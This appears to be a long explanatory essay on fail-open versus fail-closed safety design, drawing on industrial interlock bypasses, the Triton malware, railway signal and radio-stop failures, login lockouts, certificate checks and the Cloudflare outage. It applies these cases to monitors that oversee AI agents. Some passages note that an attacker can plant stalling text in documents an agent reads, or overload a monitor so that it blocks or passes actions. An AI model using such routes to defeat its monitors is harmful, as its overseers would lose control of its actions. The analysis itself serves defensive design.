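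The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how the vessel was designed to destroy leftover methomyl, a pesticide, by heating it in solvent. Methomyl releases heat as it breaks down, and it breaks down faster as it gets hotter, so too much of it at once can cause a runaway reaction. Operators were supposed to fill about 30% of the vessel with clean solvent, start the circulation pump and heat the solvent to about 135 °C before adding any methomyl. They were then supposed to add it gradually, so that it would break down before it could accumulate. Interlocks kept the feed valve closed until the temperature, pressure and circulation were right.

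Several operators told the CSB that the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some had therefore made a habit of bypassing the temperature interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature. They opened the valve by hand, and the methomyl's own heat supplied the last few degrees. This had worked before because the vessel already contained plenty of hot solvent.

An interlock whose condition can't be met during a normal startup will block every startup. Bayer could have installed a stronger heater or asked its engineers whether a lower setting would be safe. Bypassing the interlock let the operators proceed with the startup, but it also removed the protection against much lower temperatures, because a bypassed interlock lets the valve open at 60 °C as well as at 130 °C.

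That night's startup followed a long shutdown in which Bayer had replaced the vessel and the control system. Nobody put clean solvent in the vessel first. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. At about 4 a.m., an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. Because of faults elsewhere in the plant, the waste contained up to 40% methomyl, almost twice what the designers had allowed for. At the 6 a.m. shift change, the crew didn't mention that the feed had started, so the next shift didn't take the sample that might have revealed the problem.

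When the circulation pump started that evening, the vessel was at 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then rose steadily. The heater's steam valve was closed and all the heat came from the reaction, but to the operator it looked like normal heating. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent and sent two colleagues to look at it. The vessel exploded at 10:33, killing both of them.

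Bayer had several of the usual bypass rules. Operators didn't have the password needed to change a safety interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during startups so that operators could bypass troublesome systems. The control system could display the status of every interlock. Nobody arranged a substitute for the missing protection, and the laboratory samples that might have served as one took more than an hour to analyse.

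Operators also bypassed a valid trip, an easy mistake to make after a run of nuisance trips. The centrifuges, which separate methomyl crystals from liquid, kept stopping because the liquid level was too high. A faulty relay was also causing stoppages, so the operators thought the two problems were linked. They bypassed the high-level trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. The level was high because the methomyl had stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals, and the dissolved methomyl was on its way to the vessel that exploded.

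The bypass was more dangerous because the plant's hazard analysis relied on the temperature interlock, which some operators routinely switched off. The analysts assumed that the interlock and the written startup sequence would keep methomyl out of a cold vessel, and concluded that no further protection was necessary. The vessel's relief system couldn't handle such a concentrated mixture, and the original designers had concluded that no relief system could.

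It is unclear how much the managers knew. The CSB's report says that management was unaware that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. But the news release announcing the report (CSB, 2011) quotes the agency's investigations manager as saying that earlier bypasses had happened "with managers' knowledge". After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended revising the procedures for temporarily bypassing interlocks, including during startup.

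### Triton: an attack on the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to take over the controllers that would shut it down in an emergency. They reached a workstation used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and installed malware now known as Triton. Working malware on the controllers might have let them prevent a trip during a real emergency. Each controller had a physical key switch meant to prevent reprogramming during normal operation, but the plant had left it in the position that allows changes, much as supervisors at the Bayer plant had left themselves logged in.

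The attack failed because the controllers failed closed. A Triconex controller runs its program on three processors and compares their results. During the attack, a check between the processors failed, the controllers went into their safe state, and the plant shut down. Investigators looking for the cause found the malware. If the controllers had let the plant keep running after the failed check, the staff would have had much less reason to investigate.

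Shutting down exposed the intruders only because someone eventually investigated thoroughly. According to a US indictment unsealed in 2022, the malware caused two emergency shutdowns. The first, in June 2017, reportedly looked like an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. The second, in August, led to their discovery.

FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, noted that the intruders could have shut the plant down on purpose with the access they already had. They kept trying to install working code instead, so they probably wanted to do something worse than stop production. Failing closed blocked that plan, but an attacker who only wanted to stop production would have succeeded both times.

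## What do railways do when a signal fails or a stop command is forged?

Railway signals fail closed. When the equipment breaks, the signal shows stop and every train behind it has to wait. Waiting for a technician each time would strand passengers and block whole lines, so railways have detailed rules for moving trains past failed equipment. Those rules are meant for accidental faults and offer little help when attackers send trains a false order to stop, as happened in Poland in 2023.

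### The track circuit

A railway divides its track into sections and normally lets only one train at a time into each. Many railways detect trains with a track circuit. A power supply at one end of the section sends a small current along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. While the current holds the relay closed, the signal can show proceed. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay. The relay then opens, and the signal shows stop.

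The relay also opens if the power fails, a wire comes loose or a rail breaks right through. Each fault gives the same "occupied" reading as a train. A proceed signal requires a continuous current, so losing the current can only produce a stop. Engineers call this the fail-safe principle. Trip circuits in process plants work the same way.

Railway engineers call a safe failure, such as a signal stuck at red, a right-side failure. A dangerous one, such as a signal showing green while a train stands in the section, is a wrong-side failure. The fail-safe principle makes wrong-side failures rare but not impossible. For example, rust or sand on the rails can insulate the wheels, so that the current keeps flowing through the relay. eCFR's *Grade Crossing Safety*, which contains the US rules for level crossings, requires detection circuits to respond to a connection of 0.06 ohms between the rails.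 If a railway knows that rust, sand or grease is preventing detection, it must treat the crossing's warning as failed.

A stray wire can also feed current to a relay that should have opened. In 1988, such a wire kept a signal near Clapham Junction in London from showing red, and the resulting collision killed 35 people. Engineers can guard against this by making the relay depend on two separate connections, so one stray wire can't hold it closed.

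### How a British train passes a failed signal

A signaller who sees that a section is "occupied" has to find out whether it contains a train or a fault. If the equipment has failed, the signaller can authorise a driver to pass the red signal. RSSB's *Rule Book Master Manual* (2018), from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board, describes the procedure:

1. The signaller confirms that the reason is one of 16 that the rules permit, such as a defective signal.
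2. The signaller makes sure that the line ahead is clear, closes any controlled level crossings to road traffic, and checks the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. If the signalling system can't confirm the route, the signaller first stops any train on a neighbouring line that wrongly set points could put in danger.
3. The signaller tells the driver why the train has to pass the signal and how far it may go, and gives the instruction to proceed at caution.
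4. The driver presses a button to override the automatic system that would otherwise brake the train at the red signal.
5. The driver goes slowly enough to stop short of an obstruction, even if the line looks clear, and crosses points at no more than 15 mph. If the next signal shows proceed, the driver still can't assume that the line up to it is clear.

Normally, the track circuit shows that the section is empty. In this procedure, the signaller's checks and the driver's eyesight replace it, and the low speed gives the driver time to react.

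When a fault affected several signals, the 2018 rules required a more elaborate procedure called emergency special working. Staff clamped and padlocked any points whose position the signaller couldn't confirm. The signaller let a train in only when the line was clear as far as a particular signal beyond the fault, and dictated a written ticket to the driver. The first train crossed the points at no more than 15 mph and checked them on the way. Later trains could run at up to 50 mph because people had secured the points and a train had already crossed them safely.

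Since December 2025, a single procedure called extended block working has covered both planned signalling work and unexpected failures, according to RSSB's *Passing a signal at danger or an end of authority* (2025). An earlier revision let signallers authorise a driver to pass two successive red signals if the same fault had caused both, which had required emergency special working or a similar procedure under the 2018 rules. RSSB expected the change to improve reliability by reducing the time signallers spend giving authority. Delays at failed signals create pressure for a quicker way past them, as spurious trips do in a plant.

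Whether a driver may pass a red signal without the signaller's permission depends on the type of signal. On Sydney's network, drivers need authority to pass an "absolute" signal at stop, but may pass a "permissive" one after waiting, under certain conditions (RailSafe, 2022). Railways typically use absolute signals where tracks meet and permissive ones where the main danger is running into the train ahead, which drivers can avoid by going slowly and keeping watch.

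### When positive train control fails on the way

Positive train control (PTC) is a US system that brakes a train automatically if the driver doesn't. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA 2022), it enforces speed limits and stops trains from entering a work zone without permission or passing over switches (points) in the wrong position. PTC resembles an agent's monitor more closely than a track circuit does, because the driver runs the train and PTC intervenes only when the driver is about to do something dangerous.

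If PTC fails after a train has left its first station, the train may continue at reduced speed. eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, which gives the rule as it stood in July 2026, sets these limits:

| Protection that remains | Passenger train | Freight train carrying poisonous gas or similar | Other freight train |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block signals | 40 mph | 30 mph | 40 mph |
| Block signals beside the track | 59 mph | 40 mph | 49 mph |
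| Signals in the cab, with automatic train control | 79 mph | 79 mph | 79 mph |

The speed limits fall as the remaining protection gets weaker, and in most cases they are lower for cargo that would do more harm in a crash. On lines where PTC is also the only way to send drivers their orders, the railway must set up an absolute block after a failure, which keeps other trains out of the section ahead. Until it does, the train must keep to restricted speed, which is at most 20 mph and slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see.

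The crew must report the failure as soon as they safely can. If the faulty equipment is on the train, the train may go no further than the next place designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. This limit keeps the exception temporary, as the end time does for a plant's bypass. A railway can propose its own procedure instead, but the FRA will approve it only if it is at least as safe.

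Suppose a passenger train normally runs at 79 mph on a line with block signals. If an attacker disables PTC and the train is limited to 59 mph, 100 miles takes 102 minutes instead of 76. The train loses its automatic protection, but with the same braking force its stopping distance is about 44% shorter, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the rule required the train to stop, the attacker could strand it, and if the rule allowed full speed, the attacker could leave it unprotected at 79 mph. The 59 mph limit reduces both the delay and the danger an attacker can cause, although the train is still less safe than it was with PTC.

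How a railway should respond to a failure depends partly on whether the train has already left, because a train that stops between stations blocks the line, while one that hasn't departed can stay in the station. For some years, trains could also depart under the en-route limits if positive train control (PTC) failed to start up, but that temporary exception has expired. In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed conditions for operating in three situations in which PTC temporarily isn't controlling trains, including some movements of passenger equipment without paying passengers (FRA, 2024). The July 2026 text of the en-route rule doesn't include those conditions.

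### The risks of running without protection

Procedures for passing a red signal depend on people, who make mistakes that the equipment wouldn't. In February 2016, a dispatcher near Bad Aibling in Germany used a special signal authorising a driver to pass a red one. The red signal was working correctly, keeping the train off a single track that another train was already using. The two trains collided head-on, killing 12 people. Like the operators at Bayer who bypassed the centrifuges' high-level trip, the dispatcher overrode a valid stop.

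Restarting a stopped train can also cause confusion. After a train passed a red signal at Bethnal Green in London in 2018, investigators reminded railway staff that only a signaller, or certain people working with one, can authorise a train to move. Drivers must never treat an instruction from anyone else as permission. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Operational incident following signal passed at danger, Bethnal Green, 8 April 2018* (2018) also warns that a driver who has stopped unexpectedly may be under severe stress, so signallers and control staff need to check that the driver understands them.

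These cases show how degraded working can go wrong, but they don't give its accident rate. A useful comparison would need to count both the trains that pass failed signals safely and the risks of leaving trains where they are, such as passengers climbing out onto the track.

### Crossings that warn when no train is coming

A level crossing that fails closed warns road traffic. US rules require fail-safe control circuits, so many faults make the lights flash and the gates come down when no train is near, which is known as a false activation under the rules. In the opposite fault, an activation failure, the crossing gives less than 20 seconds' warning of a train or doesn't show that a train is on the crossing.

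A false activation looks like the harmless kind of failure, since road traffic only has to wait. But drivers who have waited several minutes for no train may decide that the lights are broken and drive across. If it happens often at one crossing, they may learn to ignore the lights altogether, including when a train is coming. eCFR therefore requires railways to respond to both kinds of failure. They must warn train crews before they reach the crossing, notify the police, and limit trains' speed unless someone is there to direct road traffic:

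| Who is directing road traffic | Warning doesn't work | Warning runs with no train |
|---|---|---|
| A flagger for each direction, or a uniformed police officer | Normal speed | Normal speed |
| A flagger, but not for each direction | 15 mph | 15 mph |
| Nobody | Train stops, and a crew member gets down to stop the traffic | 15 mph |

The 15 mph limit for a false activation would make little sense if motorists always obeyed the lights. The regulation contains no figures on how many don't, so the limit is only indirect evidence that false warnings make people less careful. A railway may also switch off the faulty warning if it follows the stricter procedure for a crossing without a working warning.

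Railways must report every activation failure to the FRA within 15 days. For false activations, they only have to keep records for at least a year and let the FRA inspect them. The national reports therefore count missed warnings but not false ones. An AI agent operator who logs only the harmful actions a monitor missed would likewise have no count of its false alarms.

The rules also limit who can trigger these measures, which apply once a railway receives a credible report. The report must identify the crossing, describe the malfunction and come from a railway employee, a police officer, a highway official or another public employee acting officially. Railways must also run telephone lines for reports from the public, but an anonymous call doesn't count as credible.

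### Forged stop commands in Poland

In Poland, an emergency radio command called radio-stop makes every equipped train within range brake. In August 2023, someone broadcast this command and halted at least 20 trains without needing to break into any railway computer. Radio-stop carried no authentication, so a train's receiver could not distinguish a forged command from a real one. The attack was simple because trains accepted the command over a known, unencrypted frequency, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*.

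A track circuit stops trains when its current disappears, but radio-stop works only if trains receive a signal, so someone who jams the radio channel can prevent a genuine emergency stop. Authentication would prevent the forgeries but not jamming.

Poland's long-term remedy is GSM-R, a digital railway radio system that checks which radios may join the network. Engineers were already installing it when the attacks happened, but there seems to be no public announcement that it has fully replaced the old radio-stop. Digital networks can also fail. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported that a failure in a digital communications system stopped trains across Germany for about two hours on the evening of June 23, 2026. A fault in a shared network can therefore stop many more trains than a forged radio-stop, which affects only those within range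 of the transmitter.

### Why leave a stop command open to anyone?

A radio can store a key and authenticate a stop command automatically, with almost no delay. The need for speed is therefore a reason not to make drivers type a password, but it doesn't justify leaving the command open. A driver who sees a derailed wagon on the next track may have only seconds to warn an approaching train. At 75 mph, that train covers about 335 metres in ten seconds, so the time spent typing a password could lead to deaths.

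A better argument for leaving the stop command unauthenticated is that authentication can fail. A radio's key might have expired, or a visiting train might not recognise the local key, and a genuine emergency stop would have no effect. An unauthenticated command avoids this wrong-side failure but allows forgeries, which is a reasonable trade if a forged stop causes only delay.

Whether to authenticate stop commands depends on how often attackers forge them and how often authentication would reject a genuine one. Suppose, using invented figures, that radio-stop prevents ten collisions a year, each of which would cost €10 million, and that one attack a year stops 20 trains at a cost of €2,000 each, or €40,000 in total. Authentication would save money only if it wrongly rejected fewer than one in 2,500 genuine stops, because at that rate the expected loss from collisions would also be €40,000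 a year. With ten attacks a year, the break-even rate would be one in 250. An open command can therefore be sensible while attacks are rare but become a poor choice once attackers learn to exploit it.

The argument also depends on stopping being safe. For a US system that can apply a train's brakes by radio, that assumption is doubtful.

### The end-of-train flaw

Many US freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that measures the pressure in the brake line and reports it by radio to the locomotive. The device reports about every 40 seconds, and immediately if the train's status changes, according to *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability* (Stephens, 2025). The locomotive can also apply the brakes from the rear over the same radio link.

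In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published CVE-2025-1727, a flaw in this link. The protocol uses a checksum, which can detect a garbled message but can't prove who sent it. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), an attacker with a suitable radio could send the device their own brake commands.

The case for an open stop command doesn't apply here. The legitimate sender is the locomotive at the front of the same train, so a bystander who sees an obstruction has no reason to send a command to the last wagon. Authentication wouldn't exclude anyone who needs the link, but it still has to work reliably.

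CISA warns that forged commands could stop a train suddenly or "induce brake failure", possibly by overwhelming the brake systems. An attacker might therefore use a link meant for stopping a train to leave it unable to stop. In that case, a forged stop command does far more harm than a delay, and accepting every stop command is no longer cautious.

People who know the system disagree about how easy an attack would be. Neil Smith, one of two researchers CISA credits with reporting the flaw, said that an attacker could control the brakes from far away with equipment costing less than $500, and could even shut down the national network. Chris Butera of CISA told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, although CISA rates the attack's complexity as low in its own advisory. Part of the disagreement may be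 about scale. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, points out that an attacker has to be within radio range. One person might interfere with a nearby train, but stopping trains across the country would take transmitters in many places.

The industry has known about the flaw for years. Smith found it in 2012 and worked with a predecessor of CISA to persuade the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which maintains the protocol, to fix it. According to Smith, the AAR wanted proof from real trains rather than a laboratory, and providing it would have been dangerous. In 2016 the AAR publicly disputed an article based on Smith's findings. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, found the flaw independently and presented it at a security conference in 2018. Smith later learned that someone had already reported it to the AAR in 2005. Smith submitted it again in 2024, which led to CISA's advisory.

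Siemens says no software update is planned for existing devices, so railways will have to replace or upgrade the equipment. SecurityWeek reported that the work would cover about 25,000 units in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains, and would probably begin in 2026. There seem to be no public figures on how much of it railways have completed. CISA recommends firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, but those measures do little against someone with a radio near the track. When CISA last updated its advisory, in September 2025, it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

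## What happened when computer security systems blocked on suspicion?

Railway engineers wrote most of their rules for equipment failures, while designers of login pages, network filters and web browsers expect attackers from the start. Even so, several early designs of these computer systems let an attacker block innocent users or switch off a security check.

### Account lockout

Many websites lock an account after a fixed number of wrong passwords, because unlimited guesses would eventually let an attacker in. This works well. Someone who gets 100 tries at a random six-digit code has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

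But the lock also keeps out the account's owner, and anyone who knows the username can trigger it. If five wrong passwords lock an account for an hour, an attacker can keep the owner out indefinitely with 120 wrong passwords a day. In CodeGuru's *Blocking Brute-Force Attacks*, the security consultant Mark Burnett gives the example of an online auction in which one bidder locks the others' accounts in the last minute. Burnett adds that some sites face so many attacks that they can't use lockouts, because their staff would be constantly unlocking accounts. *CAPEC-2*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of this attack as high.

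Attackers can also cause lockouts without meaning to. In 2017, IBM described QakBot infections that locked hundreds to thousands of employees out of their companies' networks. QakBot is malware that steals bank logins, and according to Threatpost, the lockouts were only a side effect.

One remedy is to slow password guessing instead of stopping it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) still require a site to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures. To keep attackers from triggering that lockout, NIST suggests using a test to screen out bots, imposing a wait after each failure that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, and checking signs such as the user's location or browser.

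Growing delays can make sabotage easier, though. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, from a foundation that publishes advice on software security, describes a lockout that starts at one second and doubles after each failure. An owner who mistypes a password once waits one second, but an attacker who guesses again each time the lockout ends can keep the owner out almost continuously for 36 hours with 17 guesses. The fixed one-hour lockout would have required about 180.

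The site could instead count failures by network address, so that attackers would lock out only their own addresses. OWASP advises against this because attackers can use many addresses. Burnett estimates that someone with 1,000 proxies (computers that relay traffic for others) could make 2,000 or 3,000 guesses without triggering a block. Blocking an address can also shut out everyone at a company or internet provider whose users share it.

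OWASP's *Slow Down Online Guessing Attacks with Device Cookies*, an older page, describes a way to tell an account's owner from strangers. After a successful login, the site stores a signed token in the user's browser. Each browser with a valid token gets its own limit, and all the others share a single limit for that account.

| What the site counts | Guesses from many addresses | Whom an attacker can lock out |
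|---|---|---|
| Failures per account | Limited | The owner, on every device |
| Failures per network address | Barely limited | Anyone who shares the blocked address |
| Failures per known device, plus one total for unknown devices | Limited | The owner, on a new device only |

With a limit of ten attempts an hour shared by all unknown devices, an attacker gets 240 guesses a day, however many computers they control. If the password is one of a million equally likely ones, finding it takes more than five years on average. During the attack, the owner can still log in from a known laptop but not from a new phone, so OWASP suggests emailing a link that makes the phone a known device.

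Microsoft uses a similar scheme for its business accounts, with separate counters for familiar and unfamiliar locations. By default, ten failures lock an account for one minute, and later lockouts last longer. Entering the same wrong password repeatedly doesn't add to the count, which helps an owner whose phone keeps submitting an old password. Microsoft doesn't promise that the scheme will never lock out a genuine user.

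Burnett still considers the simple lockout worthwhile where a break-in would be so harmful that even continuous lockouts are preferable. The same comparison of harms applies to the purchasing company's €5,000 payment.

### Intrusion prevention

An intrusion prevention system detects suspicious network traffic and acts on it, for example by telling a firewall to refuse everything from its source address.

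Every packet of data on the internet carries a sender's address, but the sender can forge it. If a company's security system blocks addresses that send suspicious packets, an attacker can send such packets under the address of the company's biggest customer, and the system will cut that customer off. The attacker only needs to know which address to forge and what kind of traffic triggers a block. As with the forged radio-stop in Poland, the receiving system acts on a message without knowing who sent it.

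A system is harder to fool with forged addresses if it blocks an address only for suspicious traffic that follows an exchange of messages, because the replies go to the address's real owner. Administrators can also list addresses that the system must never block, but then it won't block an attacker who takes over a computer at one of them.

A narrower response is to discard the suspicious packets without blocking their source address. This limits the damage from a forgery, because the customer's real packets still get through, but it also lets a real attacker keep trying from the same address.

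The device can discard packets only if it sits inline, meaning that all traffic passes through it. If it loses power or receives more traffic than it can inspect, it must fail open or fail closed. Buyers can often choose which, or install a second device as a backup.

The backup helps if the first device breaks, but a flood of traffic that overloads the first device may also overload an identical backup. Much like in a stall attack, an attacker can create that flood on purpose, either to hide a break-in if the devices fail open or to take the company offline if they fail closed.

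The official US advice in this area is still NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never completed it, and later retired the draft, saying that the comments on it no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threats.

### A certificate check that failed open

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. Someone who steals the key can pose as the bank until the certificate expires, so the organisation that issued it, called a certificate authority, can revoke it early. For years, browsers connecting to a site used a protocol called OCSP to check with the authority's server whether the site's certificate had been revoked.

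Sometimes the server didn't answer. Rejecting the certificate in that case is called hard-fail, and accepting it is called soft-fail. In *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, gave several reasons why browsers used soft-fail. Requests sometimes get lost. Hotel Wi-Fi often shows a login page that needs a certificate, but blocks access to the authority that could confirm the certificate was valid. And if every browser used hard-fail, attackers could take down many websites by flooding one authority's server.

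Langley nevertheless considered soft-fail checks useless for browsers, and ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic, for instance by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. An attacker who can do that can usually also block the browser's request to the authority, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

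According to Langley, the check also rarely stops attackers who can intercept traffic to the website but not to the authority. They can present an answer that the authority signed before it revoked the certificate, since such answers typically stay valid for days. If they control the bank's web address, they can obtain a new certificate.

Langley made an exception for signed programs. An attacker can email a victim a malicious program with a stolen signature without controlling the victim's network, but would need that control to defeat a soft-fail check, which makes the attack much harder. So a check that fails open still has value when disabling it takes more access than the attack itself. The purchasing company's monitor is closer to the browser case, because a supplier who can send the agent a false invoice can put stalling text in the same document.

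Not everyone accepted soft-fail. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* set hard-fail as the goal "to the greatest extent possible". GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommended an optional hard-fail setting in Firefox and reported that GRC's staff had used it without a single problem since its introduction. The servers were therefore reliable enough for GRC, but this is little evidence of what would have happened if every browser had used hard-fail, because attackers would then have had a reason to attack the servers.

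The servers also handled heavy traffic. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt received about 340 billion of these requests a month at its peak. With hard-fail, a long outage of this one service could have made a large part of the web unreachable. A short outage would have done less damage, because answers already stored by browsers or websites would have remained valid for days.

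### Sending the revocations in advance

Browsers eventually stopped making online revocation checks during the connection. In 2012, Google began sending Chrome a list of important revocations through the browser's normal updates. An attacker can still block these updates, but has to do so continuously from the moment of the revocation, instead of blocking a single online check during the attack.

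But the complete lists were too large for every browser to download each day. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the lists from all the authorities Mozilla trusts at about 300 megabytes. Google therefore left most revocations out of Chrome's list. Recent versions contained about 35,000 of some four million, or roughly 1%. Langley had hoped that authorities would mark the revocations that mattered for security, but mostly they didn't.

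Mozilla compressed the full set to an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox downloads an update every 12 hours and checks each certificate against its own copy, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking a request at the moment of connection. Mozilla switched this on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to drop the online check for ordinary website certificates in Firefox 142. As the share of checks using the new method rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

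A revocation can now take up to half a day to reach a browser, and longer if someone blocks the browser's updates. In return, attackers can no longer control whether a page loads by flooding one server or blocking a request.

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. Aas gives privacy as the main reason, since each request told the certificate authority which website someone at a particular network address was visiting. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, postponed its removal of OCSP to May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop depending on it (*October 2025*, 2025).

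### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and filters out attacks. One of its filters, Bot Management, scores each request by how likely it is to come from a person instead of a program. Website owners can block requests with low scores.

The filter depends on a file that lists the traits its machine-learning model uses. Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because people who run malicious bots change their methods quickly. On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The software that read the file normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The new file had more than that, and the software crashed.

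When its bot filter failed, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. The new version returned error pages for all traffic that depended on the filter, which took whole websites offline. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as a bot. Websites that blocked bots therefore turned away real visitors, while those without such a rule were unaffected. The old version treated a missing verdict as a bad one, whereas the policy check in Gemini CLI treated errors as approvals.

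Nobody had attacked Cloudflare, but its engineers first suspected an attack. For a while, only part of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers didn't start sending out a good file until 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

Cloudflare's security tools also hindered the repair. Customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings, because the login page relied on Cloudflare's bot-screening product, which had failed too. Some companies may have routed their traffic around Cloudflare during the outage, which would also have removed its protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who approved any emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them,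 which are similar to the questions process plants ask about a bypassed safety trip.

On 5 December, a second outage hit 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. It began when Cloudflare hurriedly changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in other software. Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that it had tested new software in stages but sent new settings everywhere within seconds. It also concluded that the November fault could have been stopped if the program that read the file had fallen back on tested defaults, or if the main software had let traffic pass when the bot filter crashed.

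By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the repairs. Most new settings now go to a small part of the network first, and automatic checks withdraw them if errors rise. If a component can't read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no earlier file is available, the component fails open or closed depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service, and the bot filter fails open.

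Failing open by default makes sense for this filter because one unwanted bot usually does a website little harm, while an outage affects every visitor. An outsider also had no obvious way to cause the November fault, which began in Cloudflare's own database. But if someone found a kind of request that crashed the filter, failing open would let their bots into every site that relied on it.

### Kubernetes and checks that can't reach their server

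Before Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, accepts a change such as starting a new program, it can send the change to an outside service that checks whether it complies with the operator's rules. The operator can use a setting called `failurePolicy` to choose what happens if that service doesn't respond in time. "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" accepts it. Early versions of the feature defaulted to "Ignore", and the current version defaults to "Fail".

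Failing closed can block recovery from a crash. If the checking service runs on Kubernetes and crashes, Kubernetes may need the service's approval to restart it, which the crashed service can't give. Operators avoid this by exempting the checking service and Kubernetes's own core programs from the check. Everything else still needs approval, so the exemption gives up much less protection than switching the whole check to "Ignore", which makes it fail open.

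### Earlier checks and narrower blocks

The fixes that lasted in these cases did more than switch the default. Firefox and Cloudflare now keep a recent copy of the information, so they don't need a fresh answer at the critical moment. Device tokens and packet filtering keep the check but block less. Device tokens limit the block to strangers' devices, and packet filtering limits it to the suspicious packets.

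Storing answers in advance works only when they can be known in advance. A browser can store a list of revoked certificates because the certificate authorities know about them before anyone visits the site. A company can likewise store a list of approved bank accounts, but it can't store a verdict on an invoice that hasn't arrived. Narrowing a block requires a reliable way to tell sources apart, such as a signed token. A sender's address is often not reliable enough.

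## Is stopping an agent safe?

Failing closed is safe only if blocking an action leaves things no worse than before. Industrial plants and railways have a safe state by design, such as closed valves or a stationary train. An agent may be halfway through a job when its monitor blocks it, and any harm from stopping then depends on the steps it has already taken.

### Jobs that stop halfway

Suppose the purchasing agent pays the €4,180 invoice and then tries to record the payment in the company's accounts. If the monitor blocks the second action, the money is gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, so the agent may pay it again the next morning.

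This changes the earlier cost comparison, in which blocking a good action cost €2. If blocking the accounting entry creates a 10% chance of a second payment that the company never recovers, blocking a good entry costs about €418. If a false entry would cost €500 to correct, the company should block the entry only if the chance that it is false is above 46%, compared with 0.4% at €2 per block. The company could avoid most of this cost by giving each invoice's payment a unique reference, if its bank refuses duplicates.

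Stopping an agent partway through a database migration can leave the data hard to repair. Suppose a monitor blocks an agent while it is moving customer records from an old table to a new one. Programs that read only one of the tables will then miss some customers. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an interruption leaves the old table intact. But engineers often split large migrations into batches to avoid locking the database for hours, and stopping the agent between batches leaves the records divided between the two tables.

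Stopping an agent that defends a network may be what the attacker wants. Suppose the agent has disabled one stolen account and proposes to disconnect a server that the intruder controls. If the intruder can stall a monitor that fails closed, the server stays connected and the intruder has time to copy more data, whereas the thief in the earlier example gained nothing by stalling the monitor. The intruder can probably also plant text where the agent will read it, because the agent reads the logs of compromised machines.

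### Driverless taxis that stop in traffic

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel showed that anyone could disable a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The group did this to Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco to protest against the companies' expansion. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would notify the police. Neither company seems to have announced a technical fix, and a car that ignored objects on its bonnet would be dangerous in other ways. The activists had to walk up to each car, which limited how many they could stop.

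A power cut on December 20, 2025 affected far more cars at once, darkening traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

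Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. The data showed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

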